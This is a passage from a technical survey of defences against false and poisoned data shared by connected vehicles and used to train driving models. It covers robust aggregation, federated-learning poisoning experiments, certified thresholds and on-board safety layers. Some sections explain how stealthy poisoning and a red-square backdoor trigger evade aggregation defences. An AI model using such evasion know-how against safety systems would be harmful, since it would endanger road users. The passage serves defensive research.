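In the same study, under attacks on lidar points and feature maps, a vehicle that relied only on its own occupancy map caught about 71% of phantom objects and 24% to 29% of missing ones. These figures include ordinary perception errors as well as attacks. Adding maps from other vehicles, the witnesses, raised detection to about 80% of phantoms and 38% to 43% of missing objects. Most of the missing objects that escaped detection were ordinary errors beyond the range of the maps. A vehicle's own sensors were therefore enough to detect most nearby phantoms, while witnesses helped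 more with objects the vehicle had missed.

The method fails where no honest vehicle has a view. In the simulations, honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres, but every scenario had at least three connected vehicles. A cloud that learns from trajectories has the same problem on a larger scale. On a quiet road at night, one attacker can supply most of the data, and there are few honest vehicles to check it against. An attacker with several vehicles or false identities can also send false reports that support each other.

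The check can also miss small falsehoods because, to avoid constant false alarms, it ignores conflicts below a certain area, about 2.7 square metres in one implementation. Shifting the reported position of a 4-metre-long car half a metre sideways puts only about 2 square metres of it in free space. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the 2026 study in which such shifts caused late and needless braking, found that occupancy maps caught only 5% to 13% of them in simulation. Defences that compared entire feature maps did no better, because the attack altered well under 1% of the map and so had little effect on the average.

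The study's own defence checks each object that might affect the car's planned path to see whether the shared detection agrees with the car's own. If the two differ, it compares only the part of each vehicle's feature map that covers the object. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defence caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulation and 49% to 53% on data from real vehicles.

The improvement arises because the attacker has to outweigh honest vehicles that see the car in its true position. This usually means amplifying the false signal to two or three times its normal strength, and the defence detects this amplification. In tests on single frames, the defence detected only 9% to 15% of false signals of normal strength, but these signals moved the car to the intended place in only 42% to 68% of cases, compared with 75% to 94% for amplified signals. This supports the argument that avoiding detection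 makes an attack less effective. It also shows that the loss can be modest, since an attack that succeeds half the time and usually goes unnoticed is still worth repeating.

### Trying out suspect data in a sandbox

Computer-security engineers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no harm. Pisu, Comert and Zhao (2020), in *Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Connected Vehicles via Cloud-based Sandboxing*, applied the idea to data that vehicles exchange. Their cloud service tries out the data before any vehicle acts on it:

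1. Vehicles send the cloud their own positions and speeds, along with measurements of their neighbours.
2. A particle filter combines these. It maintains many guesses about where each vehicle is, and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements.
3. The service compares each vehicle's reports with the combined estimate and looks for differences above a threshold. A vote can settle disputes, for example by treating a vehicle as false if at least half of those that can sense it disagree with its reports.
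4. The service runs a simulation with the data and passes on only the part that vehicles can safely use.

The method detected and isolated the false senders in simulations of a platoon (a line of cars that follow one another closely using shared data) and of cars choosing a route. The combined estimates were also more accurate than the vehicles' own sensors, so the system has some value even when nobody is attacking it.

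Pisu and colleagues tested data for immediate use, but an operator could extend their approach to training data. The service would train a copy of the safety-violation detector on the new reports, run it on recorded near-collisions, and release the update only if the copy still raised every alarm. The service would then be judging the reports by their effect on safety instead of by how unusual they look.

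Such a test has two gaps. A batch that delays an alarm by a hundredth of a second will pass, and so will the next hundred like it, unless the operator compares each update with a fixed early version as well as with the previous day's. A backdoor will also pass if the recordings do not contain its trigger, such as the delivery rider in yellow described earlier.

### Why a low false-alarm rate still rejects many honest reports

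In the test with all cars reporting, Huang and colleagues caught 97.3% of the late-arrival attacks and flagged 1.0% of honest trajectories. About 4% of the trajectories in that test were false. In a large fleet the share is probably far lower, and then most of the reports that the same detector rejects are honest. Suppose a fleet sends a million trajectories a day:

| False trajectories per million | False ones caught | Honest ones rejected | Honest share of all rejections |
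|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 38,920 | 9,600 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 9,730 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 973 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 100 | 97 | 9,999 | 99% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the honest share rises because there are fewer false trajectories to find while the number of honest ones hardly changes. With 1,000 false trajectories a day, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of the rejections to be correct.

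Few studies are large enough to show a rate that low. The 2024 test in which two classifiers made no errors included only 203 honest trajectories. A detector that wrongly flags 1.4% of honest trajectories would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 203.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with a rejected report. Huang and colleagues regard false alarms as the lesser problem, because a signal controller that loses even 8% of its honest trajectories still has plenty. The same is true of a map that averages speeds. But blocking every car with a rejected trajectory would shut out thousands of innocent drivers a day. Waiting for several rejections helps only partly, because a car with a faulty sensor or an eccentric driver will be rejected repeatedly.

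The cloud is also more likely to reject reports of unusual driving. The roundabout detector flagged one honest trajectory whose speed swung between 1 and 7 metres per second within 1.2 seconds, probably because of a video-processing error, and a model is better off without it. But a driver who swerves round a fallen ladder also produces an unusual trajectory. If the cloud discards such reports, the safety-violation detector never learns from the emergencies it is meant to recognise.

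Requiring two different kinds of evidence before rejecting a report reduces both problems. If two checks each had the rates in the example and made mistakes independently, together they would catch 947 of 1,000 false trajectories and reject only about 100 honest ones. Two checks against ordinary driving would not be independent, since both would reject the swerve. Comparing the report with data from other vehicles is a better second check, because the car behind also recorded the swerve and perhaps the ladder.

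## The case for learning methods that tolerate false data

In the last example, two independent checks missed 53 of every 1,000 false trajectories, and the cloud would train on those 53. Supporters of robust learning expect some false data to get through, because attackers will sometimes steal a key, fool a sensor or imitate real driving well enough to pass every test. They argue that the learning method should therefore limit how much a minority of contributions can change the model.

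The main advantage of this defence is that it works without identifying which reports are false. If more than half of a set of reported values are honest, the median of the whole set lies within the range of the honest values, whatever the others are. An engineer can calculate such a limit before any attack happens, and it covers unforeseen attacks as well as cars with broken sensors. However, the defence requires an honest majority, which a Sybil attack could take away.

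Ordinary learning methods don't provide this protection. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, measured how well simple classifiers withstand the worst possible tampering with a given number of training examples. They proved that standard methods, including support vector machines, fall short of the best achievable resistance, and designed a method that reaches it. They tested it on artificial data and heart-rhythm records, not on driving data.

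### Four filters for a model that learns online

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed filters that accept or reject each example before online gradient descent uses it to correct a model's weights slightly. They assumed an attacker who knows the filter and the whole stream of honest data, can insert examples anywhere in it, and wants the learner to end up with a particular set of weights.

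The model in their analysis is logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of their features. It might classify a driving situation as safe or unsafe from the gap and the closing speed. Each training example from the positive class moves the weights in the direction of its input, and each one from the negative class moves them the opposite way. The final weights are the starting weights plus all these changes, so the attacker can reach the target weights only if accepted examples can move the weights towards them.

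- Input size: the filter rejects any input larger than a fixed limit. An attack always succeeds quickly, because the attacker can submit small inputs in whatever direction is useful. Getting ten times closer to the target takes a fixed number of extra examples, not ten times as many. A lower limit slows the attack but also rejects honest data.
- Independent labelling: the attacker supplies the input, but a person or a trusted program supplies the label. An attack succeeds quickly if small inputs in the useful direction get the label the attacker needs. None can succeed if no combination of correctly labelled inputs pushes towards the target.
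- Distance to the class average: the filter rejects an example that is too far from the average of its class. An attack succeeds quickly if the limit is wide enough to accept an input of all zeros, because the attacker can then use small inputs in every direction again. None can succeed if the limit is tight enough and the honest examples of both classes push away from the target.
- Slab: the filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages, so the accepted examples of each class lie between two parallel planes. An attack succeeds quickly if an input of all zeros fits between them. None can succeed if that input is excluded from both classes and every accepted example pushes one way along the line while the target lies the other way.

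Between these extremes, the attack may be fast, slow or impossible. The impossibility results cover only the attacker's chosen target model, so the attacker may still be able to induce a different harmful one.

A trajectory predictor's training data is hard to label independently because whoever sends a trajectory supplies both the input and the label. For an independent label, another car or a roadside camera would have to record where the vehicle really went.

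Wang and colleagues tested the other three filters on tumour records, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of bags and sandals. The attacker added 80 to 200 examples to reverse the model the learner would otherwise have reached. The size filter was the weakest. The slab filter was probably the strongest, since it could block every attack they tried while accepting 70% to 80% of the honest examples.

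The slab and distance filters both need clean starting data. Wang and colleagues calculated the class averages from a separate set of examples that the attacker could not alter. Updating the averages from accepted reports would allow the gradual attack described earlier, while keeping them fixed would make the filters reject honest data when driving changes.

The outcome also depends on how easy the task is, as two artificial examples show. In both, the learner uses only the size filter and the attacker may add one false example for every ten honest ones. In the first task, each input is a single number, 1 or −1, and its sign is the correct answer. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. The second task has 10,000 features, and each honest example provides information about just one of them. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million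 honest examples, with a probability above 99%. This is possible because each false example can alter all 10,000 weights slightly, and the attacker can send about 1,000 false examples between two honest ones that correct the same weight.

Real data showed a similar pattern when attackers supplied 10% of the stream at positions they did not choose. The tumour records, with nine features, had the lowest error rate. On the film reviews, with 100 less regular features, the attack could cause more errors than there were false examples. The best filter settings usually accepted 70% or 90% of honest data, because stricter ones slowed learning too much. Forecasting traffic is probably closer to the harder film-review task, especially in situations that few cars encounter.

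### Combining updates from many vehicles

A model update in federated learning is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, and the simplest way for a server to combine updates is to average them. Suppose nine honest vehicles each send an increase of 0.10 for one weight, and a tenth, controlled by an attacker, sends 5.0. The mean is 0.59, nearly six times the honest value, and the attacker could make it arbitrarily large by sending a bigger number.

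Robust aggregation combines many contributions so that a minority of false ones has limited effect. The median of the ten updates is 0.10. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is also 0.10. Both methods treat each weight separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Krum would also choose 0.10.

These methods work less well if several vehicles collude. Suppose seven honest vehicles send 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15, with a mean and median of 0.10. Three colluding vehicles all send 0.13, well within the honest range.

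| Method | Result with the three colluding vehicles |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.109 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three values at each end | 0.1175 |
| Median | 0.12 |
| Krum, set to expect three attackers | 0.13 |

All the robust methods do worse than the plain mean here. The median rises because there are three extra values above the middle. Krum selects the attackers' value because their identical updates are very close neighbours. The error in one round is small, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round.

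The amount of bias depends on how much the honest vehicles disagree. If they had all sent 0.10, the attackers could not have shifted the median. Cars that drive in different cities and weather learn different things, so their updates vary more and an attacker can shift the result further.

### Experiments with poisoned vehicle models

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) show how much difference camouflage makes. They trained a model to predict a car's path from a camera image, dividing images from European roads among 40 simulated vehicles, four of them malicious. The server used ten randomly chosen vehicles in each of 30 rounds, so up to 40% of the updates in a round could be false.

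In a crude attack, malicious vehicles trained their models to make the largest possible errors. In a stealthier one, FLStealth, each malicious vehicle first trained an honest model on its own data, then trained a second model to make large errors while keeping its weights close to the honest model's. The scores below are average prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Defence | No attack | Crude attack | FLStealth |
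|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 250 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 7.55 | 3.3 million |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.52 | 5.42 |
| Test on the server's own data | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.03 |

Krum limited the damage from FLStealth, but it made the model 14% worse when there was no attack, presumably because it discarded so many honest updates. The defence in the last row tested each update on trusted driving data and rejected the four that performed worst. Because it judged updates by their effect rather than their similarity to others, imitating an honest update did not help the attacker.

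A backdoor attack got past that defence too. The malicious vehicles added a red square to 30% of their images and labelled those images with a right turn instead of the correct path. The poisoned model drove normally without the square, so tests on ordinary images revealed no problem. With the defence, the square still increased the model's error by 0.19, compared with 0.33 without it. A version of Krum that averages several updates cut the increase to 0.06, but Garg and colleagues examined the model's predictions and found that the backdoor was still there, and none of the other defences they tried stopped the attack either.

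The experiment favoured the defences in two ways. Garg and colleagues gave them the correct number of malicious vehicles, which a real server would not have. They also divided the images among the vehicles at random, although a real car's images come from its own roads and weather. In practice, honest updates would therefore differ more from one another, making a false one harder to detect.

A server can also monitor how each participant's model develops over time. *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024) tested checks of this kind on five participants learning to predict traffic speeds in central Toronto, one or two of whom sent random numbers instead of trained models. Checking whether a participant's model was getting closer to the shared one worked well both when the attacker always sent random numbers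 and when it alternated between random numbers and real training. Checking whether successive updates were similar worked well against the constant attacker but poorly against the alternating one. A third check, on whether the model's errors on the server's own data were falling, was strong against the alternating attacker and weak against the constant one. All the checks are meant to detect participants who are not really training, so an attacker who trains properly on false trajectories would probably pass.

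Roadside units that share what they have learned about false messages face a similar problem. In *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2024), one unit learned from three others, one of which an attacker had poisoned. The learning unit first ran the others' detectors on its own traffic and trusted each according to how well it performed. It then accepted only training samples that seemed useful.

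On messages with random positions, the learning unit scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, whether or not it accepted samples from the poisoned unit. Without any help, it scored 0.92. The method seems to withstand a poisoned partner, at least when the learning unit has its own correctly labelled traffic for the test.

The results were much less useful for attacks that the learning unit had never seen. The score was about 0.71. The detector caught roughly 99% of false messages but classified only 55% to 57% of all messages correctly, which implies that it also flagged more than 90% of the genuine ones.

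The strongest recent results come from Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, in this case for avoiding collisions. Ten simulated participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to control how cars accelerate and brake between other vehicles on a motorway. The simulation used drone recordings from a highway near Baltimore. Their defence, SecApp, works in four steps:

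1. The server keeps an update as a candidate only if more than half of all the updates are within a set distance of it.
2. It finds the candidate closest to the candidates' average and treats it as the centre.
3. It measures how far the centre is from the previous round's combined update, and accepts every update that is no more than a set multiple of that distance away from the previous one.
4. It averages the accepted updates.

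Zhang and colleagues then measured the share of more than 50,000 test scenarios that ended without a collision. Under every attack in the main test, this share was 100% with SecApp, compared with 8% to 15% with plain averaging. An attack called "a little is enough" makes changes to updates that are small enough for them to resemble honest ones. It cut the share to 10% with the median, 23% with the trimmed mean and 27% with Krum, while SecApp and four other defences stayed at 100%. SecApp also stayed at 100% when 40% of participants were malicious, but not when more than half were.

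SecApp's performance depends heavily on the multiple in the third step. With a multiple of 10, it prevented every collision in the test. With a multiple of 1, one attack reduced the collision-free share to 12%, and with a multiple of 100, another reduced it to 23%. An operator would have to find the right value without knowing which attack was coming, although a version that adjusted the value automatically also prevented every collision under the two attacks it was tested against.

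Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with fewer than half the participants malicious and suitable settings, training settles near a point where small changes to the model no longer improve it. Some error remains however many rounds the training runs, though larger batches of experience reduce it. The theorem doesn't establish that such a model drives safely. The evidence for safe driving comes from the simulation, in which nearly every defence scored either 100% or less than 30%. These scores clearly show which defences fail completely, but they show little about how a partly successful attack would affect driving.

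### Poisoning spread over a sequence of tasks

A fleet would keep learning for years, but none of these experiments lasts that long. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* examines whether a model can still approach the correct answer when an attacker strikes repeatedly. The model learns from a sequence of data batches, called tasks, and can't go back to earlier ones. A task might be one day's reports from a fleet. At each step, the learner fits a model to the new data, with a penalty that keeps it close to the previous model.

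The answer depends on how frequent and large the attack is, and on whether it shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise that averages out.

| Attack | Can the learner be sure of approaching the correct model? |
|---|---|
| A constant share of tasks, shifted in a consistent direction | No, even if each shift is small |
| A constant share of tasks, noise of unlimited size | No |
| A fixed number of tasks, any size or direction | Yes, with a check between successive tasks |
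| A constant share of tasks, limited noise | Yes, and a suitable penalty speeds it up |

The top row describes the attacker a fleet should worry about most, who regularly submits slightly biased trajectories. The proof shows that in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee success, because the learner can't distinguish the false shift from a real change on the road. The damage can still be bounded, as the limit for the averaging learner shows.

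The check in the third row identifies the cause of a change in the model. If the model changes sharply after today's task, today's data may be false, or it may be honest data that is correcting damage from last week. A server that measures only the size of the change can't distinguish these cases and might reject the correction.

The check therefore compares the last two updates and mathematically removes the influence of everything the model had learned before them, so the result depends only on the last two tasks. If the result is far above its recent average, the server discards both tasks and restores the model from before them, because the check doesn't identify which one was poisoned. Each rollback may lose at least one day of honest data.

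For a simple linear model, the 2026 theory proves that the final error is roughly proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. Doubling K allows up to four times the error, while doubling T alone halves it. The proof assumes that the attacker falsifies only the answers and not the inputs, that the correct relationship between them never changes, and that enough tasks provide information about every feature. The second assumption is the hardest to accept for roads, because vehicles keep learning in order to adapt to changing conditions.

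In tests on image recognition, the attacker poisoned ten of 100 tasks and the check detected all ten. In one test, accuracy hardly changed during the attack, so it was again a poor warning signal. A different method, which stores some old examples and retrains on them, worked fairly well against these occasional attacks but badly against frequent ones.

Some models update after every example and have no tasks to compare. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five such classifiers on network traffic from household and other connected devices. When the attacker gave 40% of the training examples random wrong labels, one classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 19% and another's from 94% to 29%. Two others stayed at exactly 94.2%. Their scores match those of a classifier that always predicts the larger class, so they had probably learned nothing that the attack could damage.

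The defence was adversarial training, which adds deliberately corrupted examples to each batch so that the model learns to cope with them. When there was no attack, it cut one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 11% and another's from 94% to 12%. Nwokoye and colleagues also tried software that raises an alarm when the data seems to have changed. For one classifier, the number of alarms rose from none to 15 under the 40% attack. For another, it was 13 with or without the attack, so such alarms are an unreliable sign of poisoning.

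### Alarm thresholds with a certified limit

A certified bound is a guarantee that holds for any false data the attacker chooses, up to a stated amount. The idea is easiest to see with the alarm threshold described earlier. That threshold is the 951st smallest of 1,000 recent forecasting errors, so an attacker who falsifies 50 of them could raise it without limit.

Suppose the engineer decides to allow for up to 20 false scores. The 980 honest scores alone would put the threshold at the 932nd smallest of them, since 981 × 0.95 rounds up to 932. The engineer doesn't know which scores are honest, but adding 20 false ones can only move that score later in the sorted list, to somewhere between positions 932 and 952. If the system uses the score at position 932, its threshold can't be higher than the one that honest data would have given. In general, allowing for m false scores out of n means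 using position

k = ⌈(n − m + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is again the target rate of false alarms. This makes false alarms more common even when nobody attacks:

| False scores allowed for | Position used | False-alarm rate with no attack | Highest false-alarm rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951 | 5.0% | No guarantee |
| 20 | 932 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 904 | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 200 | 761 | 24.0% | 30.0% |

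The last column applies when the attacker reports perfect forecasts to lower the threshold. Allowing for a small share of false data makes the detector only slightly less useful, but allowing for a fifth of the data to be false would make it almost useless.

An engineer who cares more about false alarms can guarantee a limit on them instead, by setting the threshold at position 952 when up to 20 scores may be false. The false-alarm rate then can't exceed 5%, but an attacker can raise the threshold until only 3% of safe driving triggers an alarm, which makes the detector miss more violations. A single threshold can't guarantee limits on both false alarms and missed violations.

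The certificate covers only the threshold. If false trajectories have trained the forecasting model to predict tailgating, a real case of tailgating will produce a small error and stay below even an uncorrupted threshold. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, one of the 2024 papers mentioned earlier, protects both the model and the threshold by dividing the data. It trains separate models on separate parts of the training data, does the same for the data that sets the thresholds, and combines the results. Each false example can then affect only one part. With 21 parts, for instance, ten false examples can corrupt at most ten, and the other 11 still form a majority. However, each model learns from much less data, which matters most for rare situations.

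### Honest reports from an icy road

The most serious objection to robust learning is that, like a content check, it can treat rare honest data as an attack. Suppose ten cars cross a bridge on a winter's day, and one crosses before dawn and slides on black ice. Its update would change the weight that controls how early to brake by 5.0, while each of the other nine would change it by 0.10. These are the same numbers as in the first example of aggregation, and taking the median again discards the outlier, even though this time it came from the only car with data about the ice.

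SecApp wrongly excluded 2.5% of honest participants when there was no attack. It excludes updates because they are unusual, so these errors could do more harm than random exclusions, which would hardly matter. The simulation gave participants varied and rare situations, and the model still avoided every collision. But Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the excluded participants had met rarer conditions than the others.

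One reply is that the server could group reports by temperature, rain and type of road, so that it compares a car on ice only with other cars on ice. The car's report would then no longer be an outlier. But an attacker needs fewer false reports to dominate a small group. Suppose ten of 1,000 reports are false, and all ten are labelled as coming from icy roads, where there are only 20 honest reports. The attacker then supplies 1% of all reports but a third of the icy group. For the averaging learner, this raises the limit on the expected shift from about 0.01 to 0.5 radii.

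Defenders can also hold an unusual report instead of deleting it, and wait for evidence from a different kind of source. A road-weather station or a maintenance crew could confirm the ice. The model would learn from the report late, perhaps after the ice had melted, but could still use what it learned in the next frost.

Examples of rare situations could also come from sources an outsider can't reach, such as test tracks, simulators and the manufacturer's own cars. The server could also use trusted examples of icy roads to test whether an update makes the model better or worse on ice. The method that performed best against FLStealth worked similarly. Using trusted data is probably the most convincing reply for dangers engineers already know about, but it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought to simulate.

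The remaining option is to treat warnings and reassurances differently. A single unconfirmed report of ice could make the detector more cautious on that bridge for an hour, while reports that a road is safer than expected would need broad agreement to change anything. An attacker who wants the detector to miss violations would then need most reports to agree with the false ones, but the driver who slid before dawn could still make the detector more cautious with one report. Attackers could still cause needless warnings by sending false reports of ice.

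## The case for a safety layer that does not depend on shared data

Supporters of a local safety layer expect an attacker to get some false data into the shared model sooner or later, so they limit what a wrong model can do. The model may set the lane, the cruising speed and the moment to overtake, but it may not override the on-board collision-avoidance software. If that separation holds, the false data wastes time and fuel without causing deaths.

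A safety layer that does not depend on shared data works however many false reports there are and however realistic they look. Robust aggregation fails once attackers outnumber honest vehicles, but a fixed rule about the minimum gap stays the same even if every shared report is false. Engineers can also check a small program that never changes far more thoroughly than a neural network that changes every week. An attacker can still spoof a car's own sensors, but this deceives only a few cars on the road at a time, whereas poisoning a shared model can affect a million.

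### A proposal, a check and a fallback

The design has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as accelerating at 1 m/s².
2. The safety layer measures the distance and speed of nearby objects with the car's own sensors and calculates whether the action leaves enough room.
3. If it does, the car carries out the action. If not, the layer changes it.
4. If no acceptable action exists, or a sensor fails, a fallback takes over, such as braking to a stop.

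Certifying such a fallback is still an open problem, according to Ali and colleagues.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to enforce such a check. Masking removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. Replacement substitutes an action already known to be safe, which can switch the vehicle abruptly from accelerating to full braking. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed, so it interferes as little as possible.

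Measurement is the step most exposed to poisoning. A radar measures distance directly, but recognising a pedestrian in a camera image takes a learned model, which a manufacturer may train on fleet data. Poisoned data could then reach the safety layer through its perception. To prevent this, engineers can train the layer's perception only on data from trusted sources, or make the layer brake for any solid object without having to recognise it.

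### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety condition into a limit on what the car may do next. It is a function b of the car's situation that is positive when the car has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The simplest version of the rule is

db/dt + κb ≥ 0,

where κ is a positive constant. The margin b may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. As b approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so a car that starts with a positive margin never uses all of it.

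For a car that follows another, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use the margin

b = d − φv − Δ.

Here d is the distance to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed, φ is a reaction time of 1.8 seconds, and Δ is a minimum distance of 3.78 metres. The distance changes at the rate v_lead − v, so the rule limits the following car's acceleration a to

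a ≤ (v_lead − v + κb) / φ.

Suppose the following car drives at 25 metres per second, the car ahead drives at 20, and κ is 0.1 per second.

| Distance | Margin b | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 51.2 m | 0.07 m/s² |
| 80 m | 31.2 m | −1.04 m/s² |
| 60 m | 11.2 m | −2.15 m/s² |
| 48.8 m | 0 m | −2.78 m/s² |

The car may hold its speed when the gap is 100 metres, but at 60 metres it must brake at 2.15 m/s² or harder, even if a poisoned model forecasts that the gap is about to widen. The calculation uses only two speeds and a distance, which the car can measure itself.

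However, the rule accounts only for the next moment and can require harder braking than the car can deliver. If the car ahead is stationary and 100 metres away, the formula requires braking at 11 m/s², but the cars in this study can brake at no more than 5.9 m/s². The rule then permits no action, even though full braking would stop the car in 53 metres.

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by looking further ahead. At each step, their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and applies the barrier rule to the smallest margin in that prediction, so the car never enters a situation that braking can't resolve. In simulations of a roundabout and a junction, the filter prevented every collision that the unprotected learned controllers would have caused. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles covering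 115 km, the protected controllers had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. The filter also prevented collisions while the controllers continued training on new maps.

But the guarantee assumes that all the vehicles cooperate and share their positions, speeds and routes reliably and without delay, so it does not hold against an attacker who lies. A purely local version would have to measure the other vehicles' positions and speeds itself and allow for not knowing their routes. It would therefore need larger margins, which would probably remove some of the 14%.

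### Less room for trusted cars, more for doubtful ones

Ahmad and colleagues combine barrier functions with shared data that may be false. In their simulated junction, which has no traffic lights, a roadside computer tells each car which others it must keep clear of. The computer also gives every car a trust score between 0 and 1:

trust = R / (R + P + h).

R is the evidence from checks the car has passed, P is the evidence from checks it has failed, and h is a constant. Older evidence counts for less. Every car starts at zero. Passing a check adds 0.6 to R, while failing one can add up to 1,000 to P.

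The score multiplies κ, so a car keeps further back from one whose reports are doubtful. In the example above, at 100 metres, the follower can hold its speed if the car ahead is fully trusted. It must brake at about 1.4 m/s² if the trust score is 0.5, and at 2.8 m/s² if the score is zero.

Two more precautions deal with false reports. A car must keep clear of every reported vehicle ahead of it, up to and including the first with a trust score of at least 0.9, so an invented car can't take the place of a real one. Each car also assumes that reported positions and speeds may be wrong by fixed amounts. If those amounts are 1 metre and 1 metre per second, the car treats its margin as 3.8 metres smaller than it appears.

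In simulations with 30 vehicles, the trust score shortened average travel times by 17% to 20% compared with ordinary barrier functions, because cars no longer had to treat all others as equally untrustworthy. An attack that combined fake cars with small false offsets caused a collision under an earlier trust-based controller but not under the new one.

The proof of safety assumes that the roadside computer can be trusted, that false offsets stay within the fixed limit, and that each car can detect the traffic directly ahead and near the points where paths merge. This last assumption matters when the computer wrongly classifies a real car as an invented one, because other cars may then ignore the real car unless they can detect it at close range. When the cars' own vision was 85% to 95% accurate at detecting objects, at least 95% of the test runs ended without a collision, which is good for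 a backup but well short of a guarantee.

### An attack on the command itself

A safety check is of little use if someone can change the command afterward. *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who adds an exponentially growing false signal to the acceleration commands of two connected cars. One of the cars was changing lanes to overtake a slower vehicle, while a human-driven car in the fast lane behaved unpredictably.

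A controller that used only barrier functions failed. The human-driven car was inside the overtaking car's safety zone for about half a second, and the manoeuvre ended early. Zhang and colleagues added a correction that grows for as long as the overtaking car's speed differs from the intended speed. With this correction, the overtaking car changed lanes in about 6.5 seconds and kept every safety zone clear.

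The proof assumes that the cars start in a safe position, that errors in estimating the human driver's movements stay within known bounds, and that a permitted action exists at every step. It also assumes that the correction can grow as large as the attack, but real brakes have a limit. An outsider who only submits false trajectories can't carry out this attack, because it requires control of signals inside the car. Such an outsider can at most cause a poisoned model to propose a bad action, which ordinary barrier functions can handle. Still, the result means that a manufacturer who relies on a local layer must also protect the connection between that layer and the brakes.

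### A robot that drives from the cloud

Recent experiments on the opposite design, in which a cloud server controls the vehicle, show the risks of having no local safety layer. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robot that sends camera images to a server. The server detects objects and lane markings and returns speed and steering commands, which the robot carries out.

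In one test, Al Islam and El-Wakeel slightly altered each image on the server, using full knowledge of the detection model. On clean images, the model found 68% of the objects, and 73% of its detections were correct. Under the strongest attack, these figures fell to 15% and 22%.

The other test interfered with the network but used no false data. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the robot stopped at all three stop signs on its track. With 250 milliseconds it missed all three, and with 5% of data packets lost it missed two. It also left its lane. A car that leaves emergency decisions to the cloud can therefore become dangerous even if every defence against false data works.

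Al Islam and El-Wakeel did not poison the model's training in either test, and they did not repeat the tests with an on-board safety layer. The experiment therefore does not measure how many failures such a layer would have prevented.

### Slower updates for everything that learns

A local layer deals with immediate danger, but the learned controller still needs updates, as does any learned perception in the layer itself. The companion defence is to make those updates slowly enough to check them:

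1. Collect: the server stores new reports, labelled by sender, without training on them yet.
2. Update offline: engineers retrain a copy of the model while the cars keep using the old one.
3. Test: they run the copy on trusted scenarios, as in the sandbox described earlier.
4. Release in stages: a small share of cars gets the new model first, and the rest follow only if nothing gets worse.
5. Roll back: if something does get worse, the cars return to the previous version.

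Ali and colleagues likewise treat models that the cloud has trained or updated as safety-relevant software that needs validation, rollback and an audit.

A staged release catches common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose 1,000 cars get a poisoned model that doubles missed violations from one to two per million kilometres. At 40 km a day each, the cars cover 4 million km in 100 days and have about eight missed violations instead of four, a difference that could still be due to chance.

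Corrections by the local safety layer provide a faster signal. If the layer normally corrects the learned controller once every 100 km, the same cars will record about 400 corrections a day, and engineers could notice a 20% rise within days. They would still miss an attack whose trigger never appears during the trial.

Rolling back works only if the attack did not affect the older version. An attacker who has submitted slightly biased trajectories for a year may have affected every version from that year, so the manufacturer needs a much older one, along with enough trusted data to retrain it. Rolling back also needs to be fast, and Waymo's update of June 2026 took about two weeks to reach every car. A car that keeps the previous version on board could switch back within minutes of receiving an instruction.

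### What the rules ask of an update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs how manufacturers update vehicle software. A manufacturer must hold a certificate for its whole update process, valid for at most three years, and protect updates against tampering. For each update, it must record the purpose, the systems that may be affected, and confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation. Before release, it must also confirm that the update is compatible with the target vehicles and assess whether it affects any approved system or anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so new model weights appear to count.

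These rules would stop an attacker from replacing an update on its way to the car. They do much less against a model that was already poisoned when the manufacturer signed it. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) describes a requirement to restore the previous version after a failed update. But a poisoned model installs without a fault, so this safeguard would not remove it.

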